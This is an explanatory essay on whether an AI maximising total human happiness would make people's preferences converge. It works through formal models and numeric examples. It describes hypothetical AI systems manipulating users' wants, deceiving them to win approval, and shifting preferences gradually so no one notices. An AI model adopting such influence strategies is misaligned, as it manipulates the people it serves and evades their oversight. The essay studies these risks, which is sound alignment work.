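# Could an AI that maximises human happiness make people want the same things?

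## What it means for an AI to maximise human happiness when wants can change

Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as people intend, often describe a system by the quantity it maximises. One candidate is an aggregate welfare target, which is a single number, such as the sum of everyone's happiness, that the designers set the AI to maximise. People's happiness depends on both what happens to them and what they want, so the AI can raise the number by satisfying their wants or by changing those wants. Some writers worry that changing everyone's wants would leave people wanting much the same things. This reduction in the differences between people's wants, or preferences, is called preference homogenisation (or preference normalisation). A preference here is a person's ranking of outcomes.

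Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) give an example in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. Alice has health problems and asks her AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Its developers trained the assistant to maximise her future satisfaction, and during training it learned that soothing her worries about her health produces more satisfaction than constantly encouraging her to eat better. So it soothes her and goes along with the fast food. Alice ends up truly satisfied, though she might have found this outcome horrifying when she made her first request.

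Alice underwent an induced preference shift, which is a change in someone's preferences that would not have happened without the AI. People often abandon diets on their own, and if Alice would have abandoned hers anyway, the assistant did not induce the change, however large it was.

### What the number counts

Whether the assistant succeeded depends on what its designers meant by happiness. If they meant felt happiness, the balance of pleasant over unpleasant experience, then it did well, at least until the bad diet started to make Alice feel ill. Felt happiness isn't tied to any particular want. Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, draw on a neuroscientific account in which pleasure is a "gloss" that certain brain regions add to a sensation. They point out that a sufficiently powerful machine could restructure human brains so that the gloss attaches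 to one easily supplied experience, such as lying still on the ground.

A second possible target is preference satisfaction, or how well the world matches a person's ranking of outcomes. The assistant failed by Alice's first ranking but succeeded by her later one. Carroll and colleagues built a formal model for such cases, the Dynamic Reward MDP, in which a person's standard of evaluation can change and the AI can affect the change. They found that the model alone does not always settle which ranking should count. The AI's influence can look welcome when the same mathematics describes a different situation. Welfare economists have usually avoided the difficulty by relying on people's preferences and choices without judging them. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) argues that this restraint becomes fragile once AI systems shape the preferences they observe.

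The third target, reported satisfaction or approval, is the easiest to record, for example as a rating, a click or a smile. Recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning generally use a target like this, since they equate reward with engagement, as Carroll and colleagues note. The assistant meets this target if Alice gives it five stars, whatever she feels and whatever she wanted. It could do so without changing her wants, by falsely telling her that the burgers are good for her. She would still want to be healthy, and would report that all was well even though she was not healthy. Muehlhauser and Helm make the relevant distinction between a desire that really comes true and one that the person merely believes has come true. An AI that can win approval by fooling people has less reason to alter what they want, so the case for homogenisation may be weaker for this target than for the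 other two.

### Adding people up

To get from Alice to a population, someone has to combine the individual scores. The standard utilitarian formula, as *Human-AI Collaboration with Misaligned Preferences* (2025) sets it out, is

W = p₁·E[u₁] + p₂·E[u₂] + … + pₙ·E[uₙ]

where there are n types of people, pᵢ is the probability that a person is of type i, and E[uᵢ] is the utility that such a person can expect. Much alignment work assumes something similar. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, list it among the field's common assumptions, that an AI serving many people should maximise the satisfaction of their aggregate preferences, and they go on to reject it.

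Suppose a thousand people each want to spend Saturday differently, each gets their wish, and each scores 8 out of 10 for happiness. The total is 8,000. It would also be 8,000 if they all wanted to spend Saturday in the same park, did so, and scored 8. What people want affects their individual scores, but the total doesn't show whether they want the same things.

So a sum doesn't reward sameness either. If an AI moved the first population towards the second, it would be for another reason, perhaps because the park is cheaper to provide or because a population of park-goers can reach 9. Other ways of combining the scores have the same problem. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) compares an AI that maximises total welfare with a "Millian" one, which would prefer to keep the population small, and a "Rawlsian" one, which would redistribute until everyone had the same consumption. These AIs would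 produce vastly different worlds, but a total, an average and a minimum all depend only on the scores, so a population of identical people can do well on any of them.

Adding people's scores also requires a common unit, and there is no agreed way to compare one person's satisfaction with another's. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, lists this as an open problem in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*. The choice of unit matters more when wants can change. The forum post *Optimisation in manipulating humans engineered fanatics vs yes men* describes an AI that has to maximise whatever the human agrees to value. It does best if the human adopts the utility function that is easiest to score highly on. Rescaling the functions can change which one is easiest, so the wants such an AI steers people towards could depend on a choice of scale made before it was switched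 on.

### Drift, homogenisation and lock-in

Discussions of AI and human values often conflate three outcomes that can occur separately. Value drift is gradual change in what people care about. Homogenisation, as above, is people becoming alike. Lock-in is a state in which values stop changing, or can hardly change, whether or not people share them.

Suppose five neighbours rate how much street music they would like in the evenings, from 0 to 10, and answer 2, 3, 5, 7 and 8. If each comes to want one point more over some years, the answers become 3, 4, 6, 8 and 9. This is drift by itself, because everyone's wants have changed, and may well change again, while the gaps between them are the same.

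Homogenisation can happen without drift. If the two keenest listeners move away and two newcomers arrive who want 2 and 3, the street's wants become 2, 3, 5, 2 and 3, though no one has changed their mind. Wei Dai's *The Preference Utilitarian's Time Inconsistency Problem* (2010) gives a grim version, in which an AI told to maximise the utilities of whoever exists might kill the present population and create people who are easier to satisfy. Less drastically, people can converge by changing what they want, and even then the average need not move. If all five original neighbours settled on 5, the mean would stay the same.

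Lock-in without homogenisation would leave the street at 2, 3, 5, 7 and 8 permanently. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) study a mechanism that could do something like this in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*. In their model, each person has an AI assistant that keeps a running average of the values its user has held and pulls the user back towards that average. The more slowly the average updates, the more it reflects the user's old values. Such a population can stay varied and still fail to adapt when circumstances change. Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, had already made the moral objection in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), asking whether anyone would want today's world run according to the prejudices of past centuries.

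Mixing these up leads to bad inferences from evidence. *The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (2026) studied simulated people, played by language models, whose starting values came from World Values Survey profiles. The researchers counted a persona as drifting if its values over the whole conversation history differed from those in its first two conversations. Few personas drifted. With GPT-4o the rate was 1.9% on a strict criterion and 0.8% on a lenient one, and even the least stable model, Gemma-4-E4B, reached only 6.4% and 2.4%. The population's spread of values was still distorted, which is possible because a displacement already present in the first two conversations does not count as drift. It would be wrong to report this distortion as homogenisation, because the values did not simply crowd into one region. The researchers also do not claim that the simulated conversations follow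 the course by which human values evolve.

### Measuring how different people are

The most common measure of spread is variance. To calculate it, we find people's average position on a scale, square each person's distance from that average, and then average the squares. For the five neighbours at 2, 3, 5, 7 and 8, the variance is 5.2. It stays at 5.2 after the uniform drift but falls to 1.2 after the two departures and arrivals.

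Variance can mislead when people gather into camps. If the neighbour at 3 and the neighbour at 5 both move to 2, and the one at 7 moves to 8, the street stands at 2, 2, 2, 8 and 8. Variance has risen to about 8.6, although five distinct positions have shrunk to two. A count of distinct groups shows this loss, but someone must decide how close two people have to be to belong to the same group, so it makes sense to look at both measures. In some long-standing social science models, as Tomašev and colleagues recount, people repeatedly average their opinions with their neighbours' until everybody holds the same one. In others, people listen only to those who already think as they do, and the population splits into separate clusters.

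Describing people's real values takes more than one scale. Tomašev and colleagues give each person a position on many scales, some of which matter to the whole society and some only to a particular community. A survey that covered only the society-wide scales could show variety holding steady while local differences disappeared.

*Human-AI Interactions and Societal Pitfalls* (2023) defines homogenisation as lower variance in what people produce with an AI than in what they prefer. Explaining their tastes to an AI takes time, so many users accept something near its default. Their essays or pictures then look alike, while their tastes remain as varied as before. So although data on outputs is far easier to collect than data on wants, similar outputs are weak evidence that people want the same things.

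### Where the worry comes from

The early objections to happiness as a target did not mention people becoming alike. Hibbard proposed that a superintelligent machine should value human happiness as it appears in faces, voices and body language. Hibbard's mailing-list message *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis* (2003) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, replying that a euphoria drug or quintillions of tiny mannequins would satisfy this target. Hibbard later answered that pictures of smiling faces would not fool a competent recogniser of happiness. Yudkowsky responded in *Magical Categories* that telling a tiny picture from a person is trivial, but that working out from training photographs what should count as a smile in new cases is a different task.

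Yudkowsky makes a more basic objection in *Not for the Sake of Happiness (Alone)*, from November 2007. An acquaintance had told him that pills would one day give the joy of scientific discovery without the discovery, and Yudkowsky said he would make sure never to take them. He values the discovery as well as the joy. He also cares whether people reached their state of mind by their own efforts or through a puppet master, even if they could never tell the difference.

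The idea that an AI might change people's wants came up on utilitarian forums at about the same time. Wei Dai traces it to a user called DanielLC, who asked in May 2007 whether it wouldn't be far less work for preference utilitarians to alter people than to make the world match what people want. Readers of Wei Dai's post disagreed about how bad that would be. One found the prospect disturbing. Another pointed to the long tradition of advice about learning to enjoy life as one finds it, and thought there were probably limits to how far people could be persuaded. Someone replied that the AI would then alter them physically.

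Russell brought the concern to a general readership with *Human Compatible* (2019). His example is a social media algorithm that selects content to maximise clicks. He argues that changing users so that their clicks are easier to predict serves this goal better than learning what they like. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, he says that one unsolved practical problem is how to keep AI systems from having an incentive to make human preferences easier to satisfy. But people can become more predictable without becoming more alike. Russell suspects that the algorithm's effect on users feeds polarisation, which on the street of five neighbours would look like 2, 2, 2, 8 and 8.

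No canonical paper makes the whole argument that a happiness-maximising AI would make people want the same things, so it has to be assembled from these parts. Muehlhauser and Helm come nearest, in a short passage of a chapter about how hard human values are to specify. They observe that satisfying one person's desire can thwart another's, so a machine maximising desire satisfaction might do best by rewiring all humans to want nothing except to lie on the ground, or some other thing that everyone can have at once. Their machine directly controls human brains. They do not discuss whether a weaker system, influencing people through conversation and recommendations over many years, would push everyone towards the same want or each person towards a different want that is easy to satisfy.

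## The case that a happiness maximiser would make people want the same things

The brain-rewiring machine that Muehlhauser and Helm imagined could set everyone's wants all at once. An AI that works through conversation and recommendations could not, but it might have the same instruction to make total happiness as large as possible. It would slowly bring people to the same wants only if changing wants raised total happiness, and if the changes that raised it most also made people's wants more alike. Alignment researchers have worked out in some detail how such an AI could gain by changing wants, while the support for convergence comes mostly from simple arithmetic and from an economic model of how governments treat their citizens.

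### When changing a want pays

Carroll and colleagues start from the Markov decision process, or MDP, the standard model of an AI that makes a series of decisions. An MDP contains the states that the world can be in, the actions open to the AI, a rule for how likely each action is to lead to each next state, and a reward function that scores every step. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and the best policy is the one with the highest expected total reward. In an ordinary MDP the reward function never changes. The Dynamic Reward MDP, or DR-MDP, removes that restriction. It has five parts:

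M = ⟨S, Θ, A, T, R⟩

S and A are the states and actions, as before. Θ is the set of cognitive states the person can be in. A cognitive state θ includes anything that affects how the person evaluates events, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) is the joint probability of the next state and the next cognitive state, so an action can change the person as well as the world. R is a family of reward functions, one for each θ, so the same event can have different rewards in different cognitive states.

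Once the person can change, an instruction to maximise their reward is incomplete, because someone has to decide which θ does the scoring. A natural choice is to score each moment by the wants that the person has at that moment. This is the real-time reward objective:

U = Σ R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁; θₜ), summed from t = 0 to t = H − 1

H is the horizon, the number of steps the AI plans for. Of the objectives Carroll and colleagues examine, this one comes closest to maximising happiness as people experience it.

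The researchers' example is a man called Bob, who at first wants nothing to do with conspiracy theories. At each step the AI can show him conspiracy material, which turns him into a believer, or do nothing, which leaves him in his natural state or returns him to it. Natural Bob gives the material a score of −100, and believing Bob gives it +100. Natural Bob gives doing nothing a score of 10. (The 10 comes from a second example, about a personal trainer who nudges a tired woman to exercise. The researchers describe the two examples as mathematically identical.) An AI that always leaves Bob alone scores 10H over H steps. One that always shows him the material loses 100 at the first step and gains 100 at every later one, for a total of 100H − 200.

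| Steps planned | Always leave Bob alone | Always show the material |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 |
| 4 | 40 | 200 |

Influencing Bob scores higher than leaving him alone from the third step, and after that its lead grows by 90 a step. The reward for doing nothing affects how soon this happens. If natural Bob were much more contented and scored 90 a step when left alone, influence would come out ahead only from the 21st step, by 1,900 to 1,890. Natural Bob's score would have to reach 100, the same as the believer's, to protect him however far ahead the AI plans.

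An AI needs no special instruction to find this strategy. To earn reward it has to learn, at least implicitly, how the world responds to its actions, and a person's changing wants are one more part of the world. Carroll and colleagues define the problem without mentioning intention at all. They compare each policy with an inaction baseline, which is how the person's wants would have developed had the AI done nothing. An objective creates an influence incentive if every policy that is best for it makes the person's wants develop differently from that baseline. In symbols, every optimal policy π* satisfies

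P(θ₀, …, θ_H₋₁ | π*) ≠ P(θ₀, …, θ_H₋₁ | inaction)

A policy that changes people's wants only as a side effect still counts.

Bob's numbers are convenient, so it is fair to ask how much depends on them. Theorem 1 in Carroll and colleagues gives a more general answer for a class of simple cases. The model must be finite, and each action must have a certain outcome. The person must have exactly two possible reward functions, belonging to an original cognitive state θ and a new one θ′. The person moves to θ′ only if the AI takes a particular influencing action in a state that it can reach, and never moves back. Let r̄ be the average reward per step in the long run, when the AI follows a policy π from a given state and cognitive state:

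r̄(π, s, θ) = lim U(first h steps) / h, as h → ∞

The theorem is that if some policy π satisfies

r̄(π, s′, θ′) − max r̄(π₀, s₀, θ) > ε

for a positive number ε, then the real-time objective creates an influence incentive once H is large enough. Here s₀ is the starting state, s′ is the state just after the influencing action, and the maximum covers every policy π₀ that never triggers the change. In plain words, if the AI can keep the changed person even slightly happier on average than it could ever keep the original one, then a sufficiently patient AI will make the change.

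The proof works because any loss from changing someone happens only once, during the fixed number of steps the AI takes to reach the right state and act. Afterwards the AI gains more than ε per step on average, so over a long enough horizon its gains exceed the loss. The theorem doesn't cover Bob, because he reverts when the AI stops. If his conversion were permanent, the two long-run averages would be 100 and 10, and the theorem would apply.

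One could object that −100 understates what is at stake for natural Bob. If he dreads becoming a believer, perhaps his dread should count for more the longer he would remain one. Carroll and colleagues reply that believing Bob could then raise his own scores, natural Bob could raise his again, and so on without end. They concede that the objective relies on two disputed assumptions, that scores add up over time and that the scores of a person's earlier and later selves can be compared. Someone who rejects either assumption can reject the verdict on Bob. But designers who set an AI to maximise total happiness over time have already built both into its objective.

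Even under the real-time objective, the AI does not always do better by changing people. In another of the paper's examples, Charlie drinks one unit of water a day and wants to drink two. The AI could frighten him about dehydration until he aims for three or four. He would drink more, but he would always fall one unit short of his aim and would also be anxious, so the AI does better by leaving him alone.

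Longer planning can also remove some incentives. Clickbait raises a user's engagement today but erodes their trust later, so a system that plans further ahead has less reason to show it. This is partly why YouTube explored longer planning horizons. But the researchers point out that a longer horizon might also introduce slower kinds of influence, such as encouraging addiction. The theorem supports the claim that people's wants are at risk wherever other wants would be easier to satisfy in the long run.

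### One outcome for everybody

Bob's neighbours need not become believers too. One might be easiest to please as an angler and another as a clock collector. For them all to want the same thing, something has to make that want an effective way to make each of them happy.

Carroll and colleagues illustrate how this could happen with a version of the cooking game Overcooked in which a person and a robot make soup together. Each soup takes three onions and one plate, and the person gets a point of enjoyment for every delivery of the kind they like. Someone who likes only plates can therefore get one point per soup, while someone who likes only onions can get three. People in this model come to enjoy what they do, and each onion a person delivers moves their taste halfway towards liking only onions. The robot can therefore raise a plate-lover's future enjoyment by blocking the plates until that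 person gives up and starts carrying onions.

The researchers consider one player, but the advantage of liking onions comes from the recipe and would be the same for anybody. If a thousand people with different tastes each played with such a robot, and the robots planned far enough ahead, every robot would gain by making its player like onions, even if it had no information about the other players.

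Making people's wants more alike can raise happiness even more directly when they have to live with a single outcome. In an invented example, three neighbours all hear the evening music on their street at the same loudness, y. Their ideal levels are 0, 4 and 8, and a neighbour whose ideal is x has a satisfaction of 20 − (x − y)². Total satisfaction is highest when the AI sets y to the average, 4. The middle neighbour then scores 20 and the other two score 4 each, for a total of 28. The AI can raise the total further only by changing what the neighbours want. Suppose it can persuade the outer two to move their ideals one unit a year towards 4.

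| Year | Ideal levels | Score of each outer neighbour | Score of the middle neighbour | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 4, 8 | 4 | 20 | 28 |
| 1 | 1, 4, 7 | 11 | 20 | 42 |
| 2 | 2, 4, 6 | 16 | 20 | 52 |
| 3 | 3, 4, 5 | 19 | 20 | 58 |
| 4 | 4, 4, 4 | 20 | 20 | 60 |

The total more than doubles and nobody's score ever falls. This is not an accident of the numbers chosen. With the music at the average, each person loses the square of their distance from that average, so the loss for the whole street is the sum of the squared distances. That is the variance multiplied by the number of people. For n neighbours,

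total = 20n − n × variance

Sameness raises total happiness on this street because everyone hears the same music. Once an AI has found the best loudness, it can raise the total further only by reducing the variance in what people want. Sameness does not raise the total in itself, as the example of the thousand people with different Saturdays showed.

The total is the same whichever want they end up sharing. If all three neighbours wanted silence and got it, they would also score 60. Meeting at 4 takes less persuasion, since the neighbours have to move 8 units between them rather than 12. But if silence were easier to provide, an AI might gain by moving all three to 0. The shared want could therefore be the most common one, the most central one or the easiest one to satisfy, depending on how much effort it takes to persuade people and to provide what they want.

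If the neighbours could choose between two squares with separate music, the AI could maximise their happiness by making each of them want one of two music levels, instead of making them all want the same one. For everyone to be fully satisfied, a population can have no more distinct wants than there are available outcomes. Laws, languages and climates tend to come in few versions per country, so this kind of AI would put more pressure on people's wants about them than on their tastes in breakfast.

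### Cheap tastes

People also compete for resources, and some wants cost more to satisfy than others. In a second invented example, one person likes walking, one likes sailing and one likes opera. The AI has 12 units of resources to divide between them, and each person's satisfaction is

√(resources received ÷ cost of the taste)

Walking costs 1, while sailing and opera each cost 4. Because of the square root, each extra unit of resources adds less satisfaction than the one before. The AI maximises total satisfaction by giving the walker 8 units and the other two 2 units each. Their satisfactions are then about 2.83, 0.71 and 0.71, for a total of 4.24.

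Suppose the sailor and the opera-goer both come to like walking instead. The AI gives everyone 4 units, each person's satisfaction is 2, and the total is 6. If only the sailor changes, the total is 5.20, so the AI gains from each conversion separately.

Unlike in the street example, the change makes one person worse off. The original walker's happiness falls from 2.83 to 2, because the others can now make better use of resources that used to go to the walker. The AI makes the change anyway, since the other two gain more than the walker loses. People whose tastes take few resources to satisfy might therefore have reason to object when others adopt those tastes. Even before the AI changes anyone, it gives the sailor and the opera-goer each a quarter of what the walker gets, because their tastes take more resources to satisfy, so they may have good reasons of their own to take up walking.

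This example favours pastimes that need few resources, whether or not they are the same. If the sailor took up birdwatching and the opera-goer took up chess, and each needed as little as walking, total happiness would still be 6. Giving people the same taste raises the total only if serving many people with that taste saves resources. Suppose each kind of pastime takes 3 units to set up, for footpaths or chess clubs, before anyone can enjoy it. Three different pastimes would use up 9 of the 12 units and leave one unit per person, for a total happiness of 3. One shared pastime would leave 9 units to divide, for a total happiness of 5.20.

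A single design, warehouse or piece of training usually costs less per person when more people use it. But sharing a taste can make people worse off when what they all want is scarce, and an AI would have to weigh that loss against the saving.

### Guessing what people want

Similar people are also easier to predict, which could make sameness valuable even when nobody has to share anything. Suppose each of the three neighbours has a private speaker at home. The AI knows that their ideal levels are 0, 4 and 8 but does not know who prefers which. Its best guess for every home is 4, and the total is 28 again. As the outer two neighbours' ideal levels move towards 4, the total rises through 42, 52 and 58 to 60. These totals are the same as with one speaker for the whole street, because an AI that can't tell people apart is in effect running a single policy for all of them.

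Real systems learn about individual users, but this takes data and effort. When people are similar, what the AI learns from one person applies to the next, so it makes fewer mistakes with new users and needs to ask them fewer questions.

Predictability is a better reason to expect pressure towards sameness from crude AI systems than from advanced ones. The variance in people's tastes matters only to the extent that the AI doesn't know them as individuals, and a capable assistant with years of a person's history would know a lot about them. If the AI has a record that a neighbour wants the music at 8 every evening, it can predict that preference however unusual it is. Shared outcomes and set-up costs remain reasons to expect pressure towards sameness however much the AI knows.

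### How governments have done it

Governments have long faced a problem like the street's, since many citizens have to live under one set of laws and public services. Alesina and Reich (2013), in *Nation Building*, model a government that can respond by making the population less varied. Citizens' ideal points lie evenly along a line from 0 to 1, and a citizen's utility in a given period is

u = g(1 − a·d) + income − taxes

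Here g is the most that the government's services could be worth to anyone, d is the distance between the citizen's ideal and what the government provides, and a is the cost of that distance. The government can choose a level of homogenisation λ between 0 and 1, which reduces the cost of distance from its original value a₀ to

a = (1 − λ)·a₀

If the government is in the middle of the line, the average distance is a quarter. With a₀ at 1, its services are worth three quarters of g to the average citizen without homogenisation, and all of g with complete homogenisation. Citizens at the ends of the line gain the most, as the outer neighbours did on the street.

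Alesina and Reich connect the model to nineteenth-century Europe. In 1860 French was still a foreign language to half of French children, and at most a tenth of Italy's population spoke what would become Italian. Governments in both countries introduced compulsory schooling and military service, extended roads and railways, and banned other languages from schools, religious services and administration.

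The model also predicts which governments do this. A fully secure ruler has no reason to, because he already has the policies he likes and extracts wealth from his territory. A democratic majority gains from some homogenisation, since public services then fit people better, and it continues until the drawbacks of going a little further would equal the benefits. Rulers who fear that democracy will replace them make the most extreme efforts. If they can get the population to share their preferences, their policies may survive even after they lose power, and people who have learned to "enjoy" the regime are less likely to overthrow it.

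Later work by some of the same economists is consistent with this. Alesina, Giuliano and Reich (2021), in *Nation-Building and Education*, again find that the threat of democratisation gives the strongest incentive to homogenise, focusing on mass primary education as the means. Alesina, Reich and Riboni, in *Nation-Building, Nationalism, and Wars*, consider states that replaced mercenaries with mass conscript armies. Elites in these states needed the population to accept fighting, so they provided more public goods and homogenised the population's culture.

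A happiness maximiser would resemble the democratic majority more than the frightened ruler. It would gain from a better fit between people and the things they share, and it would also count the gains of citizens far from the centre, which a majority looking after itself might ignore. Those gains are the largest in the formula, so it might go further than a majority would at the same cost. But it would lack the rulers' wish to keep their preferred policies and their power, which motivated the harshest episodes. The precedent therefore supports the claim that sharing creates pressure towards sameness, but it doesn't show that a benevolent maximiser would go to the same extremes.

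Homogenisation in this model need not change what anyone wants. Alesina and Reich offer three readings of λ: roads that bring distant people closer to government services, a common language that lets them use those services, and indoctrination. Only indoctrination changes people's preferences, and even then, in the formula they mind the distance less, but their ideal points don't move. A citizen might rank policies as before while caring less about which one wins. An AI using the same formula could often raise total happiness by building roads, without changing anyone's preferences.

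Rulers have also sometimes wanted people to differ. A more uniform population can communicate and coordinate a revolt more easily, so colonisers and others may prefer to keep people divided. Whether power makes people more alike depends on what rulers are trying to achieve.

### Why people might not notice

If changing your mind is unpleasant, the AI can make the street happier by changing people gradually. Suppose that each year a neighbour's score is lowered by twice the square of the distance they move that year. If the AI moved both outer neighbours to position 4 at once, each one's score would drop from 4 to −12 in the first year and then rise to 20. If it moved them one unit a year, they would each score 9, 14, 17 and 18, and then 20 after that. Over the first four years, the street's total score would be 176 with the sudden change and 196 with the gradual one. The AI therefore has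 a reason to go slowly even if it isn't trying to hide what it is doing.

The gradual route would nevertheless be hard to detect. Satisfaction would rise from one survey to the next, while the average ideal level would stay at 4, so a survey of average tastes would show no change. Each neighbour would also have an ordinary explanation. The one who used to want silence has become more tolerant, and the one who used to want the music at 8 has mellowed with age. Because their tastes would have moved in opposite directions, only someone who compared all three neighbours would see that they were converging.

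Asking people whether they mind would not help much either. By the third year the loudest neighbour wants a volume of 5 and hears 4, so the evening is nearly perfect by that neighbour's current preference. Natural Bob likewise objects only once, with a score of −100, and believing Bob then reports that all is well.

The proper test is to compare people with the inaction baseline, meaning how they would have changed without the AI. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that this baseline is hard to establish in practice. Tastes change with age, fashion and circumstances anyway. A researcher could follow a similar street where no one used the AI, but no such street would exist if everyone used it.

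### What the argument takes for granted

The AI must be able to change wants without lowering the total too much. Suppose now that the neighbours don't mind changing, but persuading one person to move by one unit takes 12 points off the total. Moving both outer neighbours by a unit then takes off 24. The first such move raises the total by 14 a year, the next by 10, then 6, then 2. An AI that plans five years ahead would make the first move, which adds 70 points over the five years, and the second a year later, which adds 40 over the remaining four. The third would add only 18, less than the 24 it takes off, so the AI would stop with the neighbours at 2, 4 and 6. An AI that plans fifty years ahead would continue until everyone wanted 4, because even the last move would add 94 points.

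A maximiser that finds people hard to persuade, or that looks only a few years ahead, might bring their wants closer together but leave real differences. Making everyone want the same things requires an AI that is either very persuasive or very patient. If persuasion took no effort, the AI would need hardly any patience, since each year's move on the street would be worthwhile within the year.

The argument also depends on using a target like the real-time objective, which scores each year by the wants people have in that year, however they acquired them. If the designers instead scored every year by the neighbours' original wants, the best possible total would be 28 each year whatever the AI persuaded them to like, so the AI would gain nothing from persuasion on this street. Targets of that kind have other problems, though.

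Finally, people must either share outcomes, save resources by having the same tastes, or be hard for the AI to tell apart. If each neighbour had headphones that cost almost nothing to run, and the AI knew what each of them liked, the total would be 60 from the first evening, even though their ideal levels would still be 0, 4 and 8.

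## The case that maximising happiness would preserve or increase variety

Once the three neighbours have headphones, the AI gains nothing by changing their tastes. If persuading them would reduce total happiness at all, it should leave their tastes alone. The same holds for any want that the AI can satisfy separately for each person, using the same resources whatever that person prefers. A program that writes songs to order needs about as much computing for a sea shanty as for a waltz, so the AI has no reason to make everyone prefer waltzes.

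Some tastes are usually easier to satisfy than others, but small differences may not matter. Suppose, as before, that persuading a neighbour to move by one unit takes 12 points off the total, and that the more standard taste then adds a hundredth of a point a year. The AI would need 1,200 years to recover the 12 points. If persuasion took off only 0.05 points, it would need five years. Variety survives in the first case because people are hard to change, so an AI that became much better at persuasion could start to erode it for tiny gains.

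### Three people and three houses

Total happiness can be lower when people want the same things. Suppose three people need homes and there are three houses: one by the sea, one in the woods and one on a hill. Each person gets 3 points of happiness from their favourite house, 2 from their second choice and 1 from their last. If they all rank the houses in the same order, one person gets 3, one gets 2 and one gets 1, so the total is 6 however the AI allocates the houses. If each person has a different favourite, the AI can give everyone their favourite, for a total of 9.

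An AI that finds all three people wanting the sea house most and the hill house least can therefore raise the total by making their preferences differ. If it persuades one of them to prefer the hill house, the total rises to 8, and if it then persuades another to prefer the woods, the total rises to 9. This AI increases variety, but it still manufactures preferences. Two people learn to love the houses they were going to get anyway, and beforehand they might object to this as strongly as natural Bob did to the conspiracy material.

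The AI could also reach 9 without variety. If it persuaded all three people that any house is as good as their favourite, they would have identical preferences and would each score 3 wherever they lived. It could also interest them all in something plentiful, such as walking. The total falls when people want the same scarce thing, and an AI can fix that by giving them different preferences, making them indifferent, or interesting them in something else. Making people indifferent may take less effort than making them differ, because the AI can send everybody the same message about contentment instead of deciding who should love which house.

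### Matching many people to many things

The loss from agreement grows with the number of people. Economists often judge an assignment by its average rank, which is 1 if everyone gets their first choice. When n people rank n houses identically, one person gets the first choice, one the second, and so on, so the average rank is always (n + 1)/2, or 50.5 for 100 people.

Nikzad (2022), in *Rank-optimal assignments in uniform markets*, proved that if each person ranks the houses at random, independently of everyone else, the average rank in the best assignment stays below a fixed number however large the market becomes. This is surprising because some houses will be unpopular. If everyone in a large market listed three favourites, about 5% of the houses would appear on nobody's list. To deal with these houses, Nikzad's proof links each person to their three favourites and also links each house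 to at least three of the people who rank it highest outside their own top three. With n people, where n is at least 50, the probability that everyone can be assigned one of their linked houses is at least 1 − 1/n³. The proof puts the average rank below 7.75 in large markets. Ortega and Klein (2022), in *Improving Efficiency and Equality in School Choice*, lower this bound to 2 using an earlier mathematical result.

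The table compares average ranks under three arrangements. The figures for people choosing in turn in a random order come from a formula by Donald Knuth that Ortega and Klein reproduce. The figures for the best assignment come from Nikzad's simulations.

| People and houses | Identical rankings | Random rankings, people choose in turn | Random rankings, best assignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50.5 | 4.2 | under 1.83 |
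| 1,000 | 500.5 | 6.5 | 1.83 |
| 10,000 | 5,000.5 | 8.8 | 1.83 |

Different tastes help people get what they want. They help a great deal even when people choose in turn without coordinating, and they help more when someone who knows everyone's rankings assigns the options. An AI that knew people well could make those assignments, so people would benefit more from their differences than they would by choosing in turn.

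Real tastes are correlated but not identical. Wang (2026), in *Random Matching Markets with Correlated Preferences*, studied such tastes in a market where men and women rank each other as partners. Each person's ranking of the other side departs at random from a common order. The probability of a ranking is proportional to φ raised to the number of pairs it orders differently from the common order. If φ is 0, everyone agrees, and if φ is 1, all rankings are equally likely. With three options and φ at 0.5, a person has a 38% chance of holding the common order and a 5% chance of holding its exact reverse.

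Wang studied stable matchings, in which no man and woman would both prefer each other to their current partners. For any fixed φ below 1, in a large market with n people on each side, the average rank in every stable matching is very likely to be close to (n + 1)/2. The gap is at most a constant multiple of log n, which is tiny compared with n. So a population with any agreement of this kind does almost as badly, by average rank, as one that agrees completely.

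This does not seriously weaken the case for variety, because φ does not measure agreement in the everyday sense. In a large market, even a φ close to 1 means that people agree about almost everything except close calls. With φ at 0.5, the chance that someone places a given option ten or more positions away from its place in the common order is below 0.2%, even if there are ten thousand options. Wang's example is that people argue about whether Harvard is better than Princeton, but few doubt that both are better than Montana State. Disagreements about nearly equal options are therefore of little use to a happiness maximiser. To bring the average rank down towards 2, it would have to make people disagree about options that are far apart, which probably takes much more persuasion.

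Average rank also leaves out how much people mind getting a lower choice. Getting your fiftieth choice matters little if you would love any of the first fifty. Nikzad describes a result by Che and Tercieux that scores assignments by value instead. In one version, a house's value to someone is a quality that everybody recognises plus a personal liking that varies independently from person to person, within fixed limits. In a large market, any assignment that leaves no way to help one person without hurting another comes close to the highest possible total value. Nearly everyone gets a house that suits them personally about as well as a house could. Agreement about quality doesn't lower the total, since someone has to live in each house anyway. The AI would lower it only if it made people's personal likings more alike.

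*Two-Sided Matching Markets with Correlated Random Preferences* (2019) shows that when people's preferences are correlated, fewer pairs could end up together in some stable matching. This makes the outcome easier to predict, but it may not make people any happier with it.

School admissions offer some evidence from real preferences. Ortega and Klein applied two standard assignment procedures to data on 10,131 students and 244 schools in Budapest, where students' preferences are correlated. Both procedures did even worse than with independent random rankings. This fits the example of the houses, but correlation may not be the only cause, because Budapest's schools also differ from the simple model in other ways, such as having many places each.

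### Several groups instead of one

Even an AI that gains by changing people's tastes may not give everyone the same ones. Suppose the five neighbours whose ideal levels are 2, 3, 5, 7 and 8 all have headphones. There is plenty of good music for listening at levels 2 and 8, so people with those tastes score 10 a year, while everyone else scores 6. Persuading someone to change their ideal level by one unit causes a one-time loss of 3 points from the total.

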